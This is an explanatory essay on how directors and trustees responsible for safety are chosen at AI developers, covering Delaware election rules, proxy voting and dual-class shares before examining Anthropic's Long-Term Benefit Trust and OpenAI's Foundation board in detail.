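# Who elects the directors and trustees responsible for safety at AI developers

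## How directors are elected and which seats bear on safety

A board of directors is the small group that heads a company and supervises its managers. In the United States, state law sets the board's powers, and for many large companies that means Delaware law. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do. The board or the bylaws (the company's internal rules) set the terms on which officers such as the chief executive serve.

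Boards at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX (which owns xAI), use these ordinary powers to make some unusual decisions. A board may have to decide whether to release a model that could help an attacker break into a hospital's computers, or whether to keep a chief executive whom the safety staff no longer trust. Who chooses the board members varies a great deal between developers, and most of the variation comes from a handful of rules in company law. Anthropic is a Delaware company, while SpaceX is incorporated in Texas and Microsoft in Washington state, but the Delaware rules are the usual point of comparison.

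### Directors, committee members and the people who choose them

A seat on a board, board committee or trust is safety-relevant if its holder can block a release, oversee safety work, or choose or remove people who can do either.

An ordinary company director votes on whatever comes before the full board, but can do little alone. Unless a company provides otherwise, a majority of the directors makes a quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid meeting), and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, four directors can hold a meeting and three of them can carry a vote. Arguments about control therefore tend to be about who fills a majority of the seats. In Delaware, however, the certificate of incorporation (the company's founding charter) can give a particular director more or less than one vote.

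Delaware board committees consist of directors, so a member of a safety committee is normally a director too. The board creates the committee and can give it nearly all of the board's own authority, except the power to change the bylaws or approve matters that require a shareholder vote by statute. A safety committee could therefore have the power to veto releases, or it could only read reports. This difference matters for a voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each signatory should designate an independent board committee to oversee the controls on its models and receive reports from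 internal and external reviewers. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. No court can enforce the accord, and a company could apparently honour the committee clause without giving the committee any power to stop a launch.

The remaining kind of seat belongs to a trustee or charity director who chooses company directors. This person may never attend a company board meeting and decides nothing about a model directly, but can replace those who do. Anthropic has such trustees, and OpenAI has a charity whose board appoints the directors of its for-profit company. Boards of this kind are often self-perpetuating, meaning that sitting members choose their successors and nobody outside the board has a vote. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were outside counsel on the design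 of Anthropic's trust, compare its trustees to the directors of a hospital because the trustees in office appoint the next ones.

### One board election from start to finish

Merrow AI is an invented Delaware company listed on a stock exchange. It has seven directors and one billion shares, each with one vote. Its annual meeting is on 10 June.

In most years, the sitting board nominates one candidate for each open seat, and nobody runs against them. A dissatisfied shareholder can nominate rivals, but contested elections cost money and are uncommon.

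Next the board fixes a record date, which determines who may vote. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, that date must fall between 10 and 60 days before the meeting, so Merrow can pick any date from 11 April to 31 May. If it picks 20 April, an investor who buys shares on 21 April can't vote them in June, but the seller can. Companies also have to ask brokers in advance how many customers will need election materials. In September 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, proposed cutting the minimum lead time for this request from 20 business days to five, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes to Modernize the Proxy Solicitation Process*.

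Merrow then sends notice of the meeting, again 10 to 60 days ahead, with a proxy statement describing the candidates and a proxy card. A proxy is the authority to vote on someone else's behalf. Few shareholders travel to annual meetings, so most, according to the SEC's investor guide *Shareholder Voting*, give their proxy to someone else, often a member of the company's management, who must vote as the card directs. The shareholder can typically mark "for" or "withhold" beside each candidate's name on the card.

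The election requires a quorum at the meeting, which by default is a majority of the shares entitled to vote, present in person or by proxy. For Merrow, that is 500,000,001 shares. A company may set a lower quorum in its certificate or bylaws, but not below one third of the shares entitled to vote.

A winning director usually serves until the next annual meeting, but the term continues until a successor is elected and takes office. A board cannot stay in office indefinitely by not holding the meeting. Once 13 months have passed since the last meeting, or 30 days since the date set for the new one, any shareholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order an election. The shares represented at that election count as a quorum, however few they are.

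Two further rules matter for safety seats. If a director resigns mid-term, the remaining directors can by default fill the vacancy, so a new member may join the board and its safety committee months before shareholders vote on the appointment. Shareholders can remove a director at any time, with or without a reason, but only if the holders of a majority of all the shares entitled to vote agree. Merrow's shareholders would need 500,000,001 votes to remove a director, though electing one can take far fewer.

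### Registered holders and beneficial owners

All of this assumes that Merrow knows who its shareholders are. The stock ledger, a list of registered holders, is the only legal evidence of who may vote, but it lists hardly any of the people who have money in the company.

A registered holder (or holder of record) is the person or firm whose name appears on that ledger. A beneficial owner is the person who owns a share's economic value when a broker, custodian or fund is the registered holder. Most American investors are beneficial owners who hold their shares through a broker or bank, or in "street name". According to the SEC, the holder of record for the vast majority of street-name shares is a central depository, the Depository Trust Company. No particular share there belongs to any particular customer, and brokers keep their own records of what each customer is owed. Merrow sends its proxy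 to the depository, which passes the right to vote to brokers and banks, and they ask their customers how to vote. The customer therefore gets a voting instruction form instead of a proxy card. The two look much the same, but the form instructs the broker, who casts the vote.

Many customers never return the form. Under a New York Stock Exchange rule dating from 1937, a broker that had received no instructions by the tenth day before the meeting could vote the shares at its own discretion on "routine" matters, which the exchange took to include uncontested director elections. The rule made little difference while most people held shares in their own names, as they did with about 71% of securities in 1976. By the early 2000s, intermediaries held roughly 85% of exchange-traded shares. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Order Approving Proposed Rule Change*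 (2009), which gives both figures, ended the practice. Some investors had told the SEC that brokers tended to side with management, and that their votes had saved directors whom other shareholders were campaigning to defeat.

Since 1 January 2010, a broker without client instructions may not vote in a director election, contested or not, except at an investment fund. A working group of the New York Stock Exchange had argued that director elections are too important to be considered routine, and the SEC added that brokers voting at their own discretion have no economic interest in the company. Of 137 commenters, 28 openly supported the change, 12 opposed it, and 93 of the rest urged the SEC to hold off. Cravath's *SEC's Amendment to NYSE Rule 452* (2009) points out that the rule binds every broker that is a member of the exchange, wherever the company is listed, so it also covers elections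 at Nasdaq companies.

Silence, then, no longer counts as support. It does lower turnout, the share of the votes that could be cast that is cast.

A broker must follow its customers' voting instructions, but a fund manager ordinarily decides for itself how to vote the shares in a saver's fund. Delaware law gives the vote to whoever holds stock in a fiduciary capacity, that is, on trust for others. Intermediated voting is voting by a fund manager, broker, pension fund or investment vehicle on shares held for others. Some managers now offer pass-through voting, which lets a fund's investors direct the votes on the fund's shares or choose a policy for those votes.

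### Plurality, majority and the withheld vote

Under Section 216 of the Delaware Code, directors are elected "by a plurality of the votes of the shares present" unless the company has written its own rule. Plurality voting means that the candidates with the most votes win, however few those votes are. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 216*, a teaching text for law students, likens it to a first-past-the-post election. If nine people run for Merrow's seven seats, the seven with the most votes are elected.

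Plurality voting makes sense in a contested election because it always fills the seats, but it produces stranger results when there are only as many candidates as seats. Shareholders who refuse to support a candidate can withhold their votes, which has no legal effect because there is no rival to benefit. *Election of Directors* (Reder, 2009) states that, given a quorum, an unopposed candidate with any votes in favour wins, "no matter how many votes are withheld". Suppose holders of 700 million Merrow shares take part, and holders of 650 million of them withhold their votes from the director who chairs the safety committee. She keeps her seat with the other 50 million votes, though a single vote would be enough.

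Under the alternative, majority voting, a candidate must receive more votes for than against. On the same figures, the chair would lose. But a director serves until a successor takes office, so if she was already on the board, losing the vote would not by itself remove her. Delaware addresses this in section 141(b), which lets a director promise in an advance letter to resign if she fails to receive a specified vote, and lets her make that promise irrevocable. The casebook calls this a way to "jerry-rig" a majority requirement, which seems fair.

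Companies can adopt majority voting in their certificate or bylaws. Shareholders can also pass a bylaw that sets the vote required to elect directors, and the board may not repeal or amend it. Hamermesh, a Delaware law professor, recorded that in 2011 the Council of Institutional Investors asked for some form of majority vote to become the default in Delaware's statute, at least in uncontested elections. The default is still plurality.

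Shareholders may also soon find it harder to propose changes themselves. Currently, a qualifying shareholder can require a company to include an eligible proposal, such as one for a majority-voting bylaw, in its proxy materials. A 2026 SEC proposal, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals*, would abolish that federal right and leave the matter to state law and company rules. If neither gives shareholders that right, they would generally have to prepare and distribute their own materials to seek votes for a proposal, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule*.

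Cumulative voting, another counting rule, helps minority shareholders win seats, though in Delaware it applies only if the company's certificate of incorporation provides for it. Each shareholder gets as many votes per share as there are seats to fill and may cast them all for one candidate. With seven seats, a group holding a fraction *x* of the voted shares can give one candidate 7*x* votes. To fill all seven seats, the other shareholders must spread their 7(1 − *x*) votes over seven candidates, which gives each at most 1 − *x* if they divide them evenly. The group is therefore sure of a seat if 7*x* exceeds 1 − *x*, that is, if *x* is above one eighth. Under plurality voting, the same group could win no seats against a united majority.

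### Shares and boards that depart from the standard pattern

One share, one vote is also a default. A certificate can create supervoting shares, which have more votes than their economic value would give them. If Merrow's founder holds 100 million shares with ten votes each, and outsiders hold the other 900 million with one vote each, the founder owns 10% of the company and casts about 53% of the votes. That makes Merrow a controlled company, meaning a listed company in which one holder or group has most of the votes for directors. The stock exchanges excuse controlled companies from some of their independence rules, including the requirement that most directors be independent.

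Another device gives a class of shares its own directors. Merrow could issue a single special share to a trust and let that share elect four of the seven directors. The founder's 53% would then decide only the other three seats. By default, only the trust could remove its four directors without cause, and if one of them left, the other three trust-elected directors would pick the replacement. Anthropic uses both devices. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that, under the company's revised prospectus, one share belonging to a company of the co-founders carries 50.1% of general shareholder votes, and one share belonging to the trust elects and removes a majority of the board.

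A classified board, or staggered board, protects sitting directors, whether careful or careless, by dividing them into groups that come up for election in different years. Delaware allows at most three groups. If Merrow splits its seven seats into groups of two, two and three, no annual meeting can change more than three of them, so a challenger needs two meetings to win a majority. In the meantime, shareholders can remove the other directors only for cause, such as misconduct, unless the certificate provides otherwise.

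### What a public benefit corporation requires of its directors

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both public benefit corporations, but this legal form does not by itself ensure safety. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose stated in its certificate of incorporation. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it is serving those people and that purpose, but it need not make the report public.

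The duty is real but hard to enforce. Under the statute, outsiders have no claim, because a director owes no duty to a person merely because the company's conduct or public purpose affects that person. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Suppose Merrow is a public benefit corporation worth $400 billion, or $400 a share. Listing would reduce the holding plaintiffs need from 20 million shares, worth $8 billion, to 5,000 shares, worth $2 million.

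An institution can then sue fairly easily, but winning is harder. Directors meet their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Unless the certificate is stricter, a director without a conflict of interest does not act in bad faith or disloyally merely by striking the balance badly, and directors most often risk paying damages themselves for bad faith or disloyalty. The law would probably protect a board that released a dangerous model after a careful discussion, as well as one that kept a lucrative model off the market. This room to be cautious is the corporate form's main attraction for people who worry about AI, though directors are not obliged to use it.

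The outcome therefore depends on who the directors are, and the public benefit corporation form does not change how they are elected. Delaware's ordinary corporate rules apply to a public benefit corporation except where the special provisions add to or replace them. Those provisions do not address elections, so directors are still elected by plurality vote by default.

People disagree about who should choose directors mainly because they disagree about whom to trust. Some would leave the choice to trustees with no financial stake in the company, as Anthropic does for a majority of its board. At OpenAI, a charity's board chooses the directors. Others prefer founders with extra votes, as at Meta, or shareholders voting in proportion to their stakes. A smaller group would include employees, people whose savings are invested through the big funds, or the public.

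## Choice by independent trustees at Anthropic

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) elect most of Anthropic's directors. The Trust has room for five trustees, all outsiders who own no part of the company. This arrangement stayed in place after Anthropic's stock market listing. Trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Investors who bought in the offering got one vote per share, but they cannot vote on the directors the Trust elects.

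### The case for trustees without a stake

In an ordinary company, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors, and directors often receive part of their pay in shares. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it argued that these arrangements push directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. That may do little harm at a company whose conduct affects few outsiders, because customers, workers and suppliers deal with the company directly and can often bargain for terms that reflect how its conduct affects them.

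The argument is based on externalities, which are costs or benefits, such as factory pollution, that fall on people who have no dealings with the company. Anthropic thinks AI may create externalities on an unprecedented scale, including national security risks, economic disruption and threats to humanity, along with enormous benefits to health and safety. It also thinks the laws and norms that restrain other businesses with large externalities have yet to catch up with AI. Until they do, a company that wants to protect the public has to build some of that protection into its own governance.

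Although Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a board that always favoured profit would still answer only to stockholders. Anthropic's remedy is the Trust, which would let people who gain nothing from a rising share price choose most of the directors.

A company may have a new model ready to sell while its security team doubts that the company could stop a hostile government from stealing it. Delay would lose revenue and help a rival catch up, so directors who answer only to stockholders have an obvious reason to launch. Answering to trustees gives directors at least a reason to listen to the security team. Anthropic gives a similar example, saying the Trust can ensure that the company's leaders have an incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against nation-states, rather than simply race to market. Anthropic does not expect the trustees to get involved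 in daily business or ordinary commercial strategy, where it believes profit and public benefit mostly align. According to Morley and colleagues, the founders think Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales.

The design keeps the trustees one step away from management. Shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reversed the decision within days, an Anthropic spokesperson stressed that the Trust could not remove Anthropic's chief executive, its president or any other employee, even once it had its full powers. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported the statement and quoted Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust. She said stability was a key aim, but she thought something like the OpenAI episode could still happen at Anthropic.

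Anthropic argues more convincingly against election by stockholders than for election by trustees. If the public needs a say over the board, a regulator, a charity or some kind of public vote could provide one. Anthropic's trustees do not formally represent the public. Having no financial stake usefully removes one motive for ignoring a danger, but it doesn't give them the knowledge to recognise the danger or much reason to start a dispute over it. In 2023, Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to offer the Trust as a model for others.

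### What the Trust is and what its share can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, a form that Delaware law recognises, and its trustees run it to achieve a stated aim. That aim is the same as Anthropic's own public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust, such as children for whom a parent has set money aside, can take the trustees to court, but this trust has no beneficiaries.

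Because the Trust has no beneficiaries who can sue, someone else must be able to hold the trustees to its purpose. Morley and colleagues report that the trust agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough part of the company for long enough. It does not give the right to members of the public, whose interests are the reason for the Trust. Besides the voting trustees, the Trust has an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution with narrow powers, whose job is to keep the arrangement under Delaware law.

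All of the Trust's formal power over the board comes from one Class T share, which lets it elect the Class T directors. The share carries no economic rights and generally no vote on other shareholder matters, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The co-founders' special Class F share outvotes everyone else on most other questions.

The Trust therefore has to act through the directors. If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, they could try to persuade the Class T directors to dismiss him. If some of those directors refused, the trustees could remove them and elect replacements, and the new majority would then have to vote him out. Stopping the release of a model would take the same steps, and the trustees probably could not complete them in time, since a launch may be only days away when they hear of it.

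Anthropic partly controls what information the trustees receive. Under the 2023 terms, they get advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the business or its organisation, but they cannot veto those actions on the basis of that notice. They can also request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, which Morley and colleagues describe as a broad power with some exceptions. For example, Anthropic may withhold material to protect confidential customer information, or when the effort of supplying it would be clearly unreasonable and far exceed the benefit to the Trust. These exceptions seem sensible for ordinary requests, but they are harder to judge when a request concerns a model that only Anthropic's staff have tested.

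### How trustees come and go

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, after what the company describes as a year of searching and interviewing. They were:

- Neil Buddy Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair
- Kanika Bahl, chief executive of Evidence Action, a development charity
- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute
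- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems acting as people intend
- Zach Robinson, interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, a charity in the effective altruism movement

Before the trustees vote on a new member, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Anthropic can therefore argue against a candidate but not block one. Trustees serve one-year terms, which Morley and colleagues present as a form of accountability because the trustees regularly judge one another. Short terms could also narrow the range of views in the group. If the trustees decide by simple majority, three of them could decline to renew the other two and choose both successors.

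Only Shah remains from the original five. Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 to lead AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. The Trust then had three members for more than a year. In June 2025 it appointed Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Anthropic cited his work at the National Security Council and the State Department, and on the Defense Policy Board. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined in January 2026, when Anthropic thanked Bahl and Robinson for their service. The Trust has since added Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014. Shah and the three new trustees fill four of the five places.

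Christiano was the only one of the first five trustees whose main work was technical research on AI safety, and none of the three newcomers has that background. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's registration statement, the blogger thezvi concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. One can defend the change because trustees choose directors, and a former central banker who worked through the 2008 financial crisis has probably seen how boards and experts behave when things go wrong. But someone has to be able to tell whether a safety test was any good. If the trustees can't, the directors they choose must be able to, or must have advisers who can and who do not depend on management.

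Critics of self-perpetuating boards would add that the company chose the first trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a 2024 press account saying that Anthropic's executives picked them for expertise in fields the co-founders considered important. Anthropic says its board chose them, but the difference hardly matters here, since the chief executive and president both sat on the board. Those trustees chose the next ones after consulting the company, and so on. Outsiders would struggle to notice a slow drift towards candidates with whom management is comfortable.

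Anthropic answers that the trustees are independent because of the terms on which they serve. They have no financial interest in Anthropic, and it cannot appoint their successors. Its lawyers also defend the consultation as part of a balance between independence and a close working relationship. This is a fair answer to the charge that trustees are effectively employees. It is a weaker answer to the worry about drift, because someone with no financial interest in a company can still see the world much as its founders do. The turnover since 2023 does at least show that the founders' first choices are not a permanent group.

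Neither Anthropic's 2023 announcement nor Morley and colleagues' account gives the trustees' pay, a way to remove a trustee during a term, or a deadline for filling a vacancy. The only conflict-of-interest rule they give is the principle that trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. Matheny's departure suggests that trustees can deal with conflicts by resigning, but that was his decision and may not bind anyone else.

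### Which directors the Trust has chosen

Anthropic phased in the Trust's power to elect a majority of the board. The company's first investment documents, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would not elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic redesigned it in the meantime. Under the 2023 charter, the Trust could elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised enough money. It would elect a majority within four years in any case. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that checks on it become more important as its effects on the world grow.

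In practice the schedule was quicker than that. According to the press account quoted in the LessWrong post, the Trust was due to control two of the five seats in July 2024 and three that November. The trustees did not use this power as soon as they had it.

| Director | Joined the board | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps, co-founder and chief executive of the software company Confluent | 29 May 2024 (left May 2026) | The Trust |
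| Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell, former White House official | February 2026 | Not stated when he joined |
| Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis | By May 2026 | The Trust |

The date for Kreps comes from Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, which also records Liddell's arrival. In announcing Liddell's appointment, Anthropic said that stockholders and the Trust both elect directors, but did not specify which had elected him. Shah said the Trust chose Hastings for his leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's social challenges, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Hastings had sat on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft, and had recently given $50 million to Bowdoin College for research on AI and humanity.

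If the 2024 schedule held, the Trust could fill three of the board's five seats from November 2024, but it had filled only one. It filled a second six months later, with Hastings. Directors chosen by the Trust probably did not form a majority until the first half of 2026. By then the board had seven members, so a majority required four, and the Trust had four only if it chose Liddell or had adopted a sitting director as its own choice. Kreps stepped down on 22 May 2026, which would have reduced the Trust's choices to three of six directors.

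For over a year, most of Anthropic's directors had been chosen by people outside the Trust, although the Trust had apparently gained the right to change this. A long search for the right director is reasonable, since a hasty choice could easily be worse than an empty seat. But anyone reassured during that time by the Trust's legal right to choose a majority was relying on a power that the trustees had not fully used.

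### The seventh seat

Reports of the prospectus differ on how many directors the Trust now elects. Reuters reported four of seven. According to a summary of an Associated Press report, the Trust elects only three, and it nominates the seventh director but needs the consent of a nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

Reuters and the Associated Press are most likely describing the same rule. In the prospectus wording quoted in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors". The word "generally" leaves room for an exception. thezvi counts the Class T directors as a majority of the board but calls one of their seats "trickier". On this reading, Anthropic has four Class T seats, and the Trust fills three alone and the fourth only with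 the committee's agreement, so Reuters counted all four seats while the Associated Press left out the fourth.

This exception covers only one seat, but it is a large one because three out of seven is not a majority. If the trustees want the full board to replace the chief executive, the three directors they chose alone need one more vote under the default rule. The obvious candidate is the seventh director, whom the founders' side had to accept before he or she could join. The founders could not install a loyalist, since the nomination belongs to the Trust, but they could keep out anyone they expected to be difficult. The seat will most likely go to someone acceptable to both sides. That person may be a perfectly good director on most questions, but would also decide the outcome of a serious dispute between the trustees and the founders.

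The two sides might also fail to agree on anyone. With the seat empty, the board would have three directors chosen by the Trust and three elected in votes where the founders' share carries 50.1%. A motion that splits the board three to three fails. Management doesn't need a board vote for everything it does, so a deadlock usually suits the managers. For example, if a release doesn't need board approval, a tied vote to stop it would let it go ahead. A tied vote to dismiss the chief executive would leave him in his job.

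The general wording suggests that the Trust may be able to remove the seventh director without permission. That would give it limited influence over a director who disappointed the trustees, because the Trust would lose a possible fourth vote and need the committee's consent for a replacement.

The Class T seats are a majority of the board, but calling the Trust's power a board majority overstates what the trustees can do over the founders' objections.

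### Board committees and controlled-company status

Anthropic has put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on its nominating committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carried a Reuters account of the October filing. She is the company's president, the chief executive's sister and, as Financial Express notes, the chair of the board. Nasdaq ordinarily expects independent directors to control nominations, but Anthropic is exempt because it is a controlled company.

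Commentators disagree about who the controlling holder is. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's newsletter, connects the status to the founders' Class F share, which Anthropic arranged to issue just before the offering. The Reuters account connects it to the Trust, as does UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, which relays CNBC's reporting. The Trust is the better answer because the founders' share carries no vote on Class T directors, so its 50.1% decides only a minority of the seats. Three seats would not make the Trust a controlling holder, so Anthropic must be counting the seventh seat as the Trust's fourth for Nasdaq's purposes, despite the consent it requires.

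Anthropic set up the Trust so that people outside the business would choose most directors. Somewhat perversely, that power now exempts the company from having to keep its own president off the nominating committee. If the Associated Press summary is right, that committee also vets the Trust's deciding nominee. The exchange's rules allow this, and Anthropic has disclosed it, but it means that the trustees and the managers whom their directors supervise have influence over each other.

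Hastings is the board's lead independent director, and Narasimhan and Liddell make up its safety and risk committee. Neither committee member is an AI researcher, but Narasimhan runs a company that must show regulators convincing evidence that a drug is safe before selling it, which is closer to the problem of releasing a powerful model than most business experience. Under Delaware's default rules, a committee of two needs both members for a quorum and can act only if both agree. Either member could therefore hold back a model if Anthropic needed the committee's approval to release it, or prevent a halt if the committee's only power were to order one. It is not possible to tell from the membership alone which arrangement applies.

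### Amending, overriding or ending the Trust

Anthropic wanted to be able to fix a bad design without making the Trust easy to abolish, so the 2023 documents allowed three ways to change the Trust's powers. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a board majority. Finally, in what Anthropic called a failsafe, a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would grow as the Trust's powers did.

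Investors' possible power to override the trustees has drawn more criticism than any other part of the design. The LessWrong post asks whether investors could use it against trustees who became inconvenient. The 2024 news that the Trust would soon be able to elect three of five directors settled the post's concern about the undisclosed milestones, but not its concern about investors. The trustees may avoid making a decision if a few large shareholders can undo it.

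Anthropic had already answered this objection in its 2023 announcement. It argued that an arrangement like this is rarely right at the first attempt, so there has to be a way to fix a Trust that goes wrong, even if the trustees refuse. A rising threshold makes sense on that view, since the need for changes should fall with experience while the stakes go up. The weakness in the answer was that Anthropic did not give the percentages, so outsiders could not tell how easily the Trust could be overridden. At a threshold of 60%, the founders and a few big investors might have been able to override it whenever they agreed. At 90%, any holder with a little over 10% of the votes could have blocked an override.

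The listing has changed who can override the Trust. According to thezvi, the founders can now do so if the employees join them, since staff other than the founders have Class E shares that vote on certain special matters. On any question where the Class F share votes, everyone else has a combined 49.9%, so outside investors cannot reach a simple majority without the founders, let alone a supermajority. Google and Amazon, two of the investors critics had in mind, also receive Class N shares, which carry no general vote.

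An objection about insiders has largely replaced the old one about investors. The trustees' main job is to choose directors who supervise the managers, and the most senior managers are among the people who can change the trustees' powers. The need for employee support is a check on this, because Anthropic's staff might side with the trustees in a dispute over safety, but they might also side with the founders. At OpenAI in 2023, most of the staff backed the chief executive against the board that had dismissed him.

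All of this was hard to assess for three years because the full terms of the trust agreement were secret. Anthropic and its lawyers described the agreement in 2023, including the override and the stockholders' right of enforcement, but they left out the numbers for the override and the size of the holding required for enforcement. Anthropic's defence, so far as it made one, was that it had explained the structure publicly while it was still experimenting. That was more than a private company had to do, but Anthropic was also asking people to trust it partly because of the Trust, and they could not check the terms that mattered most.

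The listing forced Anthropic to disclose more. It published seven drafts of its registration statement, and The Legal 500 found that the first contained no founder share. The Trust held control at that point, and the company added the Class F share in a later draft. This shows how much a company can alter a trustee's position without changing the trustee's own share.

The prospectus also provides for a future without the Class T share. The Standard quotes Anthropic as saying it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If the share passed to somebody with no duty to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, but these are a weak substitute because they are hard to enforce.

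The Trust could become stronger as the founders leave. International Business Times reports that if, for 90 consecutive days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds the Class F share, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' and employees' special shares disappear. thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. The board would also split into three groups with three-year terms. By default, directors on such a board can be removed only for cause, so the trustees would keep their freedom to replace a director mid-term only if the charter preserved it.

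## Choice by a charity's board at OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, appoints the whole board of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells ChatGPT. Anthropic's trustees elect only a majority of their company's board. The Foundation also has a board committee that can hold back a model's release. It therefore has greater formal powers than Anthropic's trustees, but most of the people who exercise those powers also sit on the Group's board.

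### The case for a charity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and in December 2024 it proposed to end the nonprofit's control over that business. It said that investors providing money at this scale needed conventional shares and a less unusual structure. In May 2025 it dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control. According to Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*, the chairman, Bret Taylor, said the decision followed talks with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. OpenAI completed a revised restructuring in October 2025, when the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group.

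OpenAI's *Our structure* calls the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". The reasoning is that a charity has no owners seeking a return and the law obliges its directors to serve its purpose, so the people choosing the company's board have a legal duty to put the mission first.

A public official can also enforce that duty. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings spent a year reviewing the restructuring. She wanted the safety mission to come before investors' financial interests, the nonprofit to keep control of the business, and the deal to treat the nonprofit fairly. She announced afterward that OpenAI had accepted a structure that "requires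 primacy for safety and security". Her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that do business or hold assets in his state, and recorded his conditions in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General, 2025).

A charity's clearest advantage over Anthropic's Trust is in who can enforce its purpose. Only Anthropic and certain large, long-standing stockholders can hold the trustees to their purpose, whereas an attorney general can take the Foundation's directors to court without owning stock. But an attorney general has many other duties and relies mostly on a private company for information about it. According to California Attorney General Rob Bonta's agreement with OpenAI, he relied solely on information and representations from the company.

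The mission is also so broad that two directors could both sincerely support it and still disagree over whether to release a model this month or next year. In The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* (2026), a scholar of nonprofit accountability observed that OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 no longer said that its AI should "safely" benefit humanity. The attorneys general made the mission somewhat more specific by requiring the Group to adopt the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. But Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the original plan, points out that this promise is not in the Group's certificate of incorporation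 and so does not legally bind the Group.

### From the Foundation's board to the Group's board

Choosing a Group director takes two steps, and the first is choosing the Foundation's directors. The Foundation is legally OpenAI, Inc., which its founders set up as a non-stock corporation, according to registration papers from OpenAI (2017). It therefore has no shareholders to elect its board, and its sitting directors choose new ones. The attorneys general's conditions left that choice to the board. They reserve no seat for an outside nominee, set no term limits and do not require anyone to approve a new Foundation director.

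In the second step, the Foundation appoints the Group's directors through a special class of stock, Class N common stock. Under the California agreement, it has the "sole power and authority" to appoint them for as long as it holds that stock. Its ordinary shares alone would not give it this power. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the Group, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%, so Microsoft would have had slightly more votes than the Foundation in a normal election.

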